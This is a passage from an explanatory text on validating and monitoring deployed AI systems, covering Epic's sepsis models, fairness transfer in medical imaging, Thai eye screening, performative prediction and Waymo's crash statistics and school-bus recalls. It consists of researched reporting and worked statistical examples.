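The two sides had defined sepsis differently, and Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that billing habits vary between hospitals and that clinicians miss cases. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), so its test changed the target as well as the hospital.

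Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, kept the hospital the same to show how much the target matters. They calculated the model's performance on 77,582 stays at Michigan three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
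| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids or a relevant laboratory test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Such orders can raise the model's score, so clinicians may already suspect sepsis when an alert appears. When scores calculated after these orders were excluded, the model did slightly worse than guessing. Part of this drop may occur because the model has less data early in a patient's stay.

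A seller can therefore quote a high AUC honestly, but a buyer who hears only the number can't tell what it means. A claim that the AUC is 0.8 needs to state how the illness is defined and when the prediction has to be available.

The Epic sepsis model's performance also varies by hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because very sick patients show many of the signs of sepsis without having it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations of the model.

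### Epic's second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that development had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study can't have prompted it. The company also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires signs of both infection and organ failure. The new model combines many decision trees, and Epic's customers can train it on their own patients' records.

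Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the updated model at four health systems that had switched to it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Wong had also worked on the 2021 study. The team collected data on 227,091 encounters after the switch, while the old version still ran in the background for comparison.

| Health system | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score at which the model finds 60% of cases | Alerts that were right at that score |
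|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one everywhere. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the developer's figures were close to what outsiders found.

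The thresholds carry over less well. A threshold of 37 finds 60% of the cases at Emory, but Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to find 60%, so a hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's threshold would find fewer. The threshold also failed in the London mammography trial, even though the AUC held up.

The study also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If the model detects 60% of the remaining cases at a given threshold, it detects no more than about 42% of the total.

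Each health system trained the model on its own records, so the four systems ran four different models. A good result at MetroHealth is evidence that Epic's training procedure works, but Emory's model still needs its own test, just as a model trained with a new random seed does. Wong and colleagues can't say how the model performs without local training.

The alerts may also have affected which patients counted as having sepsis, because Sepsis-3 counts a patient only if clinicians order cultures and antibiotics, and an alert might lead them to do so. The share of patients with sepsis stayed at its earlier level in all four systems, which suggests that this effect was small. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the model without showing clinicians its scores. They trained it on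 about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, and tested it on 198,494 later ones.

They then compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for a definition that US hospitals use in quality reports, and 0.85 for the one the CDC uses to track sepsis nationally. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms under Sepsis-3, the model found 82% of cases, but only 11% of its alerts were correct. The share of correct alerts was about the same at Michigan in 2021, but the model found far fewer of the cases there.

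In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one, according to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues. Four years earlier, external validation had shown that the old model was weak, but nobody had to act on the finding.

### How a gap between groups becomes a loss of robustness

At Mass General Brigham, the model's AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all encounters. Two-thirds of those encounters were with emergency patients who went home without being admitted. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and they are easy to tell apart from the very sick. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of the sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75. A hospital that used the same model only for such patients would get a much lower AUC than 0.89.

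The arithmetic is simpler for accuracy, because average accuracy is a weighted mean. If group g makes up a share w_g of the patients and the model's accuracy for that group is a_g, then

average accuracy = Σ w_g · a_g

Suppose a model classifies 95% of patients in group A correctly and 70% in group B. If 90% of patients belong to group A, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70, or 92.5%. At another hospital, where half the patients belong to each group, the same model's overall accuracy is 82.5%, even though its accuracy within each group is unchanged.

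The ten-point loss equals the change in group B's share, 40 percentage points, multiplied by the 25-point gap in accuracy between the groups. With a five-point gap, the same change in the mix would lower accuracy by only two points, and with no gap it would have no effect. People usually object to such a gap because it is unfair to group B, but it also makes average accuracy depend on the mix of groups.

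*Worst-group performance* is the system's performance on the group for which it does worst, here 70%. As long as accuracy within each group stays the same, the average can't fall below this figure, whatever the mix of groups. It is therefore a natural floor for a robustness claim that covers every possible mix. The guarantee no longer holds if group B's accuracy falls at the new hospital.

Accuracy for the worst group can also affect which model is better. Suppose a second model is 90% accurate for group A and 85% for group B. Its average accuracy is lower than the first model's at the first hospital (89.5% against 92.5%) but higher at the second (87.5% against 82.5%). The two models have equal averages when group B makes up a quarter of the patients. A developer who looks only at average accuracy at the first hospital will pick the model that does worse at the second.

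### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training reduces the average error, so it pays little attention to a small group. Developers can instead have the training algorithm reduce the error of whichever group is doing worst at the moment:

choose the model that minimises max over g of (average training error in group g)

The method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that it fails on its own with large neural networks. Such a network can learn all its training examples perfectly, which leaves no training error in any group for the method to reduce. But the network still does much worse on new examples from some groups than from others.

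The remedy was to keep the network from fitting the training examples perfectly, either by stopping training early or by adding an unusually strong penalty for large weights. The network then still makes errors on the worst group during training, which group DRO can work to reduce. Together with group DRO, this raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. Ordinary networks don't need such strong regularization to do well on average, which may be why developers had not noticed how much it matters for small groups.

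Somebody has to define the groups in advance and record which group each training example belongs to. A hospital may not know a patient's ethnicity, and a developer who hasn't thought of grouping patients by type of scanner can't protect those scanned with a rare type.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested models on shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training images, or photos from wildlife cameras in new places. Models with ordinary training did substantially worse on the new sources than on the old ones, and the special training methods available at the time generally failed to close the gap. As with the image classifiers that Taori and colleagues tested, success on a shift that researchers had designed did not guarantee success on a real one.

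### Whether fairness survives a move

A developer cannot establish a model's fairness once and assume it will hold wherever the model is used, because fairness also depends on the setting. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, tested two medical models and found that fairness did not carry over to new settings for either.

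Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three predictions. On other cases from the same service, accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest gap was 12.86 points. Results were similar across ten training runs, so the pattern did not depend on one random seed.

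The other model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. The team trained it on 80% of a set of 17,641 patients from a Boston hospital's general units, then tested it on other patients from those units and on 10,442 from the hospital's two cardiac units. The gap between age groups was about seven points in both places, but the model did relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for them in the cardiac units. A report that gave only the size of the gap would not have shown this difference.

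The team then tried to repair the intensive-care model by adjusting its predictions so that error rates would be the same at every age. In the general units, where they made the adjustment, the accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units it rose to 11.4 points, which a hospital that tested only the general units would have missed.

Schrouff and colleagues also developed a way to find out why. They tested whether the move had changed the patients' age and sex, the illnesses of patients of a given age and sex, or how the photos looked for a given illness, age and sex. To test each one, they reweighted the cases until the two places matched on the others that could influence it. All three had changed for the skin model. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more common among them, and the cases came with different numbers of photos.

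If only the mix of ages had changed, a fairness repair made at the first site could have carried over, just as a model that performs equally well in every group keeps the same average performance when the mix changes. There is no such guarantee when the illnesses and the pictures change too. Schrouff and colleagues warn that their tests can miss changes when samples are small and can't detect changes in things nobody recorded. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that fairness will carry over.

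In a larger study of how often this happens, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the task, the patient groups to protect, the training method, its settings and the random seed. They measured fairness as the difference between two groups in how often the model missed an illness. With ordinary training, this gap reached 30 percentage points between age groups. Several special training methods, including group DRO, could nearly close such gaps on other X-rays from Boston with little loss of overall performance.

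They then tested the models on X-rays from elsewhere in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The models that performed best overall in Boston were usually also the best elsewhere. Fairness carried over less consistently. Across 16 combinations of a task and a way of dividing patients, the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was as high as 0.98, but it was weak in three combinations and negative in five. In those five, a model chosen for being the fairest in Boston tended to be less fair at the other sites.

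An earlier version of the study, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, follows one model in detail. It was trained on X-rays from Stanford to recognise patients with no illness, and there it wrongly cleared sick women and sick men about equally often, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points. In Boston the difference was 3.2 points. The model had become worse for both, but its error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. In general,

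gap at the new site = gap at the old site + (rise in errors for group 1 − rise in errors for group 2)

so a developer who closes the gap at the old site has dealt with only one of the terms.

Developers normally have to choose a model before they see data from the new site. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making that choice. The X-ray models had learned to recognise a patient's age, sex and race, although nobody had trained them to, and the models that encoded more of this information had larger fairness gaps. On average, choosing the model that encoded the least of this information gave smaller gaps at new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston.

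This rule is useful, but the evidence for it is narrow because the thousands of models were all tested on the same five outside collections of X-rays. Only one of these recorded race, so the study's findings on fairness between races at a new site come only from testing models from Boston at Stanford. The rule can also be wrong for some illnesses. For example, sex affects the risk of breast cancer, so a model that ignored it would lose useful information.

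The sepsis studies of 2026 are more encouraging. Wong and colleagues compared AUCs by age, sex, race and ethnicity at all four health systems and found no large differences beyond those explained by the groups' sepsis rates. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients. Perhaps local training helps, because each hospital's model is trained on the kinds of patients it will be used for. But even if AUCs are equal, the model will miss a larger share of sick patients in one group if they tend to get lower scores, because all patients share one threshold.

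### Do robustness and fairness pull together?

Cooper and colleagues cited fairness as a precedent for how the profession might treat robustness, but the two goals also appear to be directly linked. When the gap in accuracy between groups is smaller, average accuracy depends less on the mix of patients, so work on one goal helps with the other. The X-ray results also support this link. A model that uses a patient's age as a shortcut may be both unfair to some age groups and unreliable at a hospital where age and illness are related differently.

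However, training a model to withstand small changes to its inputs can widen the gaps in error rates between categories. Suppose a program sorts photos of cars and cats by a single score. Car scores cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and cat scores cluster around 5 with a standard deviation of 2. With equal numbers of each, the program makes the fewest errors if it labels every photo scoring above 1.93 a cat. It then misclassifies 2.7% of cars and 6.3% of cats.

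Now suppose the developer wants the program to stay accurate even if an attacker moves a score by one unit. The car scores are so close together that such an attack would push many of them over the threshold, so the best threshold under attack is higher, at 2.42. On unaltered photos, the program now gets only 0.8% of cars wrong, but 9.8% of cats. The gap has grown from under four percentage points to about nine because the higher threshold reduces errors on cars but increases errors on cats.

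Experiments with image classifiers have shown the same pattern. Training against worst-case changes to pixels reduced their accuracy much more on hard categories, such as cats, than on easy ones, such as cars, even when the training set contained equally many photos of each. The averages that developers usually publish hide these differences. For example, the average accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifier doesn't show which of the 1,000 categories lost the most accuracy. If the categories are diseases, accuracy may fall most for the rare or subtle ones.

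Fairness can also conflict with other things a hospital needs. Yang and colleagues found that models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration, so a stated risk of 20% was closer to the truth for one group than for another. For age groups, the correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 in recognising healthy patients. Northpointe cited a related conflict in its defence.

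Much of the disagreement seems to come from using "robustness" to mean several different things. When the mix of groups changes, closing the performance gap between them improves robustness by definition. When each input is subject to a small attack, protecting against it can reduce accuracy on the categories that are hardest to recognise. When a system moves to a hospital in another country, where the patients, illnesses and cameras all differ, the evidence so far indicates that nobody can predict the effect from the first site alone.

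A developer can close the gap between 95% and 70% by making the model less accurate for group A, until both groups get 70%. The model is then perfectly robust to changes in the mix of groups, but the change has helped nobody. Asking for the worst group's accuracy as well as the gap reveals this, because that accuracy is still 70%.

### Small groups, hidden groups and the next hospital

The groups that most need checking often have too few cases for a precise estimate of a model's performance. At Mass General Brigham, the category "multiracial or other" had 36 sepsis cases in 2,268 encounters. If a model finds 80% of the cases in a group of this size, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. With the 4,520 cases among white patients, it is about one point. To reduce the smaller group's margin to two points, the researchers would need about 1,500 cases, which would take the nine hospitals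 almost 20 years to collect at the study's rate.

A published confidence interval can also be narrower than it should be. Dutta and colleagues list 1,397 stays that began in obstetrics, with one case of sepsis among them. The AUC for this group is 0.80, with an interval from 0.78 to 0.81. With a single case, the AUC is the share of the other patients who scored lower than that patient. The interval is narrow because there are many patients without sepsis, and it doesn't measure whether the model would recognise the next patient who has it. Under the CDC's definition of sepsis, which also gave one case, the AUC is 0.04.

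Small groups make the worst-group figure unreliable. Suppose a tester divides patients into 20 groups with 36 cases each, and the model's true detection rate is 80% in every group. By chance alone, the lowest measured rate will average below 70%. A regulator might penalise the developer for a gap that doesn't exist, or a developer might dismiss a real gap as chance. The tester can guard against both errors by naming the groups of concern in advance and testing the apparent worst group again on new patients.

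The choice of groups can also hide a problem. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for young men and older women, and 70% accurate for young women and older men, with equally many people in each group. Reports by sex and by age would then show 80% accuracy for men, women, the young and the old. Yang and colleagues therefore also looked at combinations of sex and race, but each further division leaves fewer patients in each group. The EU's duty to report accuracy by group doesn't remove this difficulty.

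The relevant groups need not be demographic. For the sepsis model, how patients entered the hospital made a bigger difference than their race or sex. For the mammography system, part of the difference came from the X-ray machine.

However many hospitals have successfully validated a model, it may still perform poorly at the next one. Suppose four hospitals have tested it, and a fifth is as likely as any of them to have the lowest AUC. The model then has a one-in-five chance of doing worse at the fifth than at all the others. Lowering that chance to 5% would take results from 19 hospitals. This calculation assumes that the hospitals are a fair sample, but those that publish validations tend to be large and to employ researchers. Performance can also decline over time. Dutta and colleagues saw no decline over five and a half months, but changes after launch can be slower than that.

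Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients. A silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham does this before anyone acts on an alert. But the advice also makes the hospital that buys the model, rather than the company that sells it, responsible for showing that it works, and small hospitals can hardly do that. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals together had 102 cases under Sepsis-3 during the study, so they could estimate the share of cases the model finds only to within about eight percentage points. To learn more, they would need results from similar hospitals, which Epic is much better placed to collect.

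## Studies and records of systems in use

A hospital can test a sepsis model on its own patients' records before anyone sees an alert. Those records don't show how nurses will respond to the alerts, or what happens when the network is slow and the ward is full. To learn this, researchers have to watch the system in use, or somebody has to keep a record of what goes wrong.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

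Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness if doctors don't catch the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses in local clinics photographed patients' eyes, assessed the photos as well as they could, and sent them to an ophthalmologist, whose reply could take weeks. Google built a deep learning system that could give a result within minutes.

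*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compares a deep learning system with human graders on 25,326 stored images from Thailand's national screening programme. The system found 97% of the patients who needed a referral, and the graders found 74%. But the comparison left out photos that were too poor to grade.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) visited eleven clinics that used the system, watched the screening and interviewed the nurses. The developers had designed the system to reject blurred or dark photos rather than give an unreliable result. It rejected 393 (21%) of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first six months.

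Only two of the eleven clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. In a bright room the pupil stays small, so less light enters the eye and the photo comes out dark. Poor lighting had always affected the photos, but it became a serious problem only when the system began to reject them. Nurses with a long queue had little time to retake them. The clinics also had to upload every photo for grading. One nurse said that on a slow connection they had screened only ten patients in two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

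Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected photo had to see a specialist, sometimes at a distant hospital, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they feared causing needless hardship. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes a change to the rules after these findings, under which a specialist would first review the rejected photo alongside the patient's medical record and refer the patient only if necessary.

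Rejected photos can greatly reduce the benefit of an accurate model. Suppose each patient has one photo, and disease is as common in rejected photos as in accepted ones. A system that finds 97% of the cases in the photos it accepts then finds only 77% of all cases. If half of the sick patients with rejected photos make the trip for their referral, the programme catches about 87% of all cases.

The study of eleven clinics showed why the system rejected photos, which no test on gradable images could have shown. Eleven clinics are too few to predict how many photos the system would reject elsewhere.

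Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) measured the system's accuracy in live use in a larger study in the Thai programme, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. They analysed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system found 91.4% of the cases that threatened the patient's sight, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who reviewed the images. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. Nearly a third of all patients were referred because of disease, an ungradable image or poor eyesight. The system could evidently match specialists in ordinary clinics, but each referral still took some of the specialists' time. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues concluded that anyone introducing such a system has to take working conditions and workflow into account.

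### Monitoring step by step

Researchers can't stay in every clinic, so an operator has to monitor the system to notice later problems. The first step is to record data that are available immediately and don't require knowing the right answer. For eye screening, these include the brightness of the photos, the camera model, the patients' ages, the share of photos the system rejects and the share of patients it refers. In the London mammography trial, the problem was revealed by one such measure, the share of women flagged.

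The next step is to collect true outcomes, which often arrive late or never. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. If an eye-screening system wrongly clears a patient, nobody may know until the patient's sight gets worse, and another hospital may be the one to discover the error. If the system wrongly refers a patient, the specialist soon discovers the false alarm. An operator who counts only known errors will therefore see most of the false alarms but few of the missed cases.

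A random audit can correct this. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes an evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes in England, in which software took over the first reading. People would check every case in which the software found disease, plus a random 10% of the cases it cleared. Suppose such a system clears 10,000 people, of whom 20 are sick. An audit of 1,000 will find about two of them, which suggests about 20 in total. Without the audit there would be no estimate, though this one is rough because the audit could easily find none or four by chance.

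The operator then has to decide how large a change should set off an alarm. Suppose a group of clinics submits n photos a week and the system normally rejects a share p₀ of them. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the weekly share exceeds

p₀ + k · √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where the square root is the standard deviation that chance alone would produce, and k is the number of standard deviations the operator will tolerate. With 500 photos a week and a normal share of 5%, the standard deviation is about one percentage point. The alarm goes off above 7.9% if k is 3 and above 6.9% if k is 2. If the true share rises to 7%, the first alarm takes about five weeks on average to go off and the second about two.

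A lower k triggers alarms sooner but also produces more false ones. An operator who checks 20 measures every day makes 7,300 checks a year. Chance alone would set off roughly 10 alarms a year with k at 3, and more than 160 with k at 2. Staff who have to investigate an alarm every other day may stop taking alarms seriously.

This rule detects changes that are unlikely to be due to chance, but those changes may be too small to matter. With a million photos a week, a rise from 5% to 5.1% would set off the alarm, although it would hardly affect anyone. The London team instead based its limit of two percentage points on how much difference it would accept. An operator needs both kinds of limit, and someone with the authority to change the threshold or switch the system off when either limit is exceeded.

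### Predictions that change the data

Outcomes are even harder to interpret when people act on the predictions. Suppose 1,000 patients show a certain warning sign, and 300 of them would deteriorate without early treatment. A model flags all 1,000, doctors treat them, and only 100 deteriorate. In the records, 10% of the alerts are correct, but the figure would have been 30% if the doctors had ignored the alerts. The 200 patients who stayed stable because of the alerts are counted as false alarms.

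Retraining the model on these data can make matters worse. The new model learns that the warning sign means a risk of 10%. If the hospital sends alerts only for risks above 20%, the alerts stop, and 300 of the next 1,000 patients deteriorate. Another round of retraining brings the alerts back. The model keeps switching between high and low risk estimates because each version learns from data that the previous version helped to produce.

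Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of this problem in *Performative Prediction*. They let the distribution of the data depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution that results when people use that model, its expected loss in use is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ measures the error on a case z. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that its own use produces. Retraining a stable model on those data leaves it unchanged.

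For some problems, repeated retraining leads to a stable model. Suppose the risk is 30% without a prediction, and doctors respond gradually, so that each percentage point of predicted risk lowers the actual risk by half a point. A model trained on untreated patients predicts 30%, which lowers the actual risk to 15%. The next version predicts 15%, and the actual risk is 22.5%. Later versions approach 20%, where the prediction matches the result. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way if changes in the model affect the data weakly enough and the loss function meets certain conditions. In the first example, the abrupt cut-off at 20% makes the effect too strong for this proof to apply.

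A stable model isn't necessarily the best one, even by its own measure of error, and accurate predictions are not the hospital's main goal. In the gradual example, the first model was wrong by 15 points but prevented more emergencies than the stable one. To find out how much the alerts help, the hospital needs a comparison with similar patients whose doctors didn't see the alerts. It could introduce the system in one ward after another, in random order, and compare the wards that have it with those that don't have it yet.

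People outside the hospital or company may also respond to a model, like the loan applicants who make small transactions to raise their scores. The nurses who discouraged Thai patients from joining the study may also have changed the data, because patients who lived far from a specialist had more reason to decline. A monitor that records only participants would not detect this change.

### How far medical AI is monitored

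In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) states that many of these devices are evaluated mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks, methods "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The agency asked hospitals and manufacturers which measures they track, where they get their data, what prompts a closer investigation and how they respond when performance declines. It was particularly interested in methods already used on a large scale.

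The request closed on 1 December 2025 and proposed no new rules. It doesn't show how many devices anyone monitors, but the regulator probably had no settled answers to the basic questions it asked.

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined the public summaries of 692 devices that the FDA had authorised by 2023. Only 9% of the summaries mentioned a prospective study of the device after its release. Manufacturers may monitor devices without announcing it, so the true share could be higher, but a hospital could not tell from the public summaries.

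Hospitals don't always check the predictive models they use. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a 2023 national survey in which 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked it for bias. The survey covered predictive models in general, many of which are not regulated as medical devices. A single check is also much less than continuous monitoring.

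*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 authorised devices, with about 43% of the recalls coming within a year of authorisation. The recall count doesn't show whether the other 890 devices worked well or had faults that users didn't notice or report.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

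Even a perfect record of no failures gives limited assurance. Suppose a system fails independently with probability p each time someone uses it. The probability of no failure in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

p ≤ 3/n

To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 uses, a developer needs about 30,000 uses without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

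The rule assumes that somebody notices every failure. If users report only half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6/n, and the developer needs 60,000 uses without a reported failure. The uses must also be independent. During the San Francisco power cut they were not, because Waymo's cars all needed the same remote staff.

The conditions must also stay the same. A new camera or a software update can cause new failures, and after an update the old record counts only as far as the relevant behaviour is unchanged. Evidence about rare situations also takes many trips to collect. If a car meets a hazard on one trip in 1,000, it takes 30 million trips to record 30,000 encounters.

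### Waymo's crash statistics

Driverless cars have some of the best public records of any AI system. Operators in the United States must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can investigate defects. Waymo uses these reports to compare its cars with human drivers and publishes the reports' ID numbers so that other researchers can repeat the analysis.

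By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The company calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (about three instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

Human drivers don't report all their crashes to the police, so Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes using a government estimate that 32% of these crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower, so the correction explains only a small part of the difference.

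The results for single cities are less certain. In three of the five areas, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries, which its website shows as a 100% reduction. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the rate of such crashes in each of the three.

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Human rate per million miles | 95% upper bound for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
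| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. In Atlanta, human drivers would be expected to have about two such crashes over the same distance, and by chance they would have none about 15% of the time. The Atlanta figure alone therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that the cars are no safer than human drivers, although the results from the other cities make that unlikely.

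The comparison covers surface streets, not freeways. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The statistics cover crashes on those roads, but not dangerous traffic violations that don't cause a crash.

### The school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm, and other drivers must generally wait. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), lists one incident, which the agency had found in a media report. NHTSA thought there had very likely been others, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

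In a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that the cause was an interaction between two parts of the software. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July, but the fault appeared with the August release, so those miles provided no evidence about it.

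Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent, and found the cause. The company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and on 2 December decided to file a recall. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, in which the cars drove perhaps 14 million miles, or one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles were nowhere near a stopped school bus, so the rate per encounter was higher. The number of encounters is not public, but if a car met a stopped school bus every 10,000 miles, there were 1,400 encounters, and about one in 117 led to a citation. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and warned that failing to answer fully could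 lead to fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had told it of software changes. By late January the district had documented 23 incidents, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the recall. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when children were arriving or leaving.

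One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends improvements. A test of the corrected driving software alone would not have included the worker's mistake.

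Five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was stopped. Waymo's cars may well meet the standard of the average human driver even with occasional violations, but each violation fails the legal standard, which requires every driver to stop.

In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with one into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the date on which Waymo reported the update complete. This suggests that the update did not solve the whole problem, but it doesn't show that the update failed to help. If there were 12 incidents in the two months before the update and 18 in the six months after it, most would have come after the update even though the monthly number had fallen by half. The number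 of cars and the miles they drove also changed.

Outsiders can't calculate the violation rate, because NHTSA's public document treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. But citations miss violations that nobody sees or films, and schools are closed for much of the summer, so the cars meet fewer buses. If the cars had met 3,000 stopped buses since March, all with reliable cameras, having no citations would put the upper bound on the violation rate at one in 1,000 encounters.

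Other faults have also been limited to particular conditions. In May 2026 NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles that might drive into standing water, and in June it acknowledged one of 3,871 that might enter closed construction zones on freeways. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two more recalls in November, days after California barred the cars from its freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. The cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to remain stopped when police officers signalled by hand. These faults are consistent with the 95% reduction in serious crashes, because that figure is an average over all the conditions on city streets.

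### Missing reports and missing denominators

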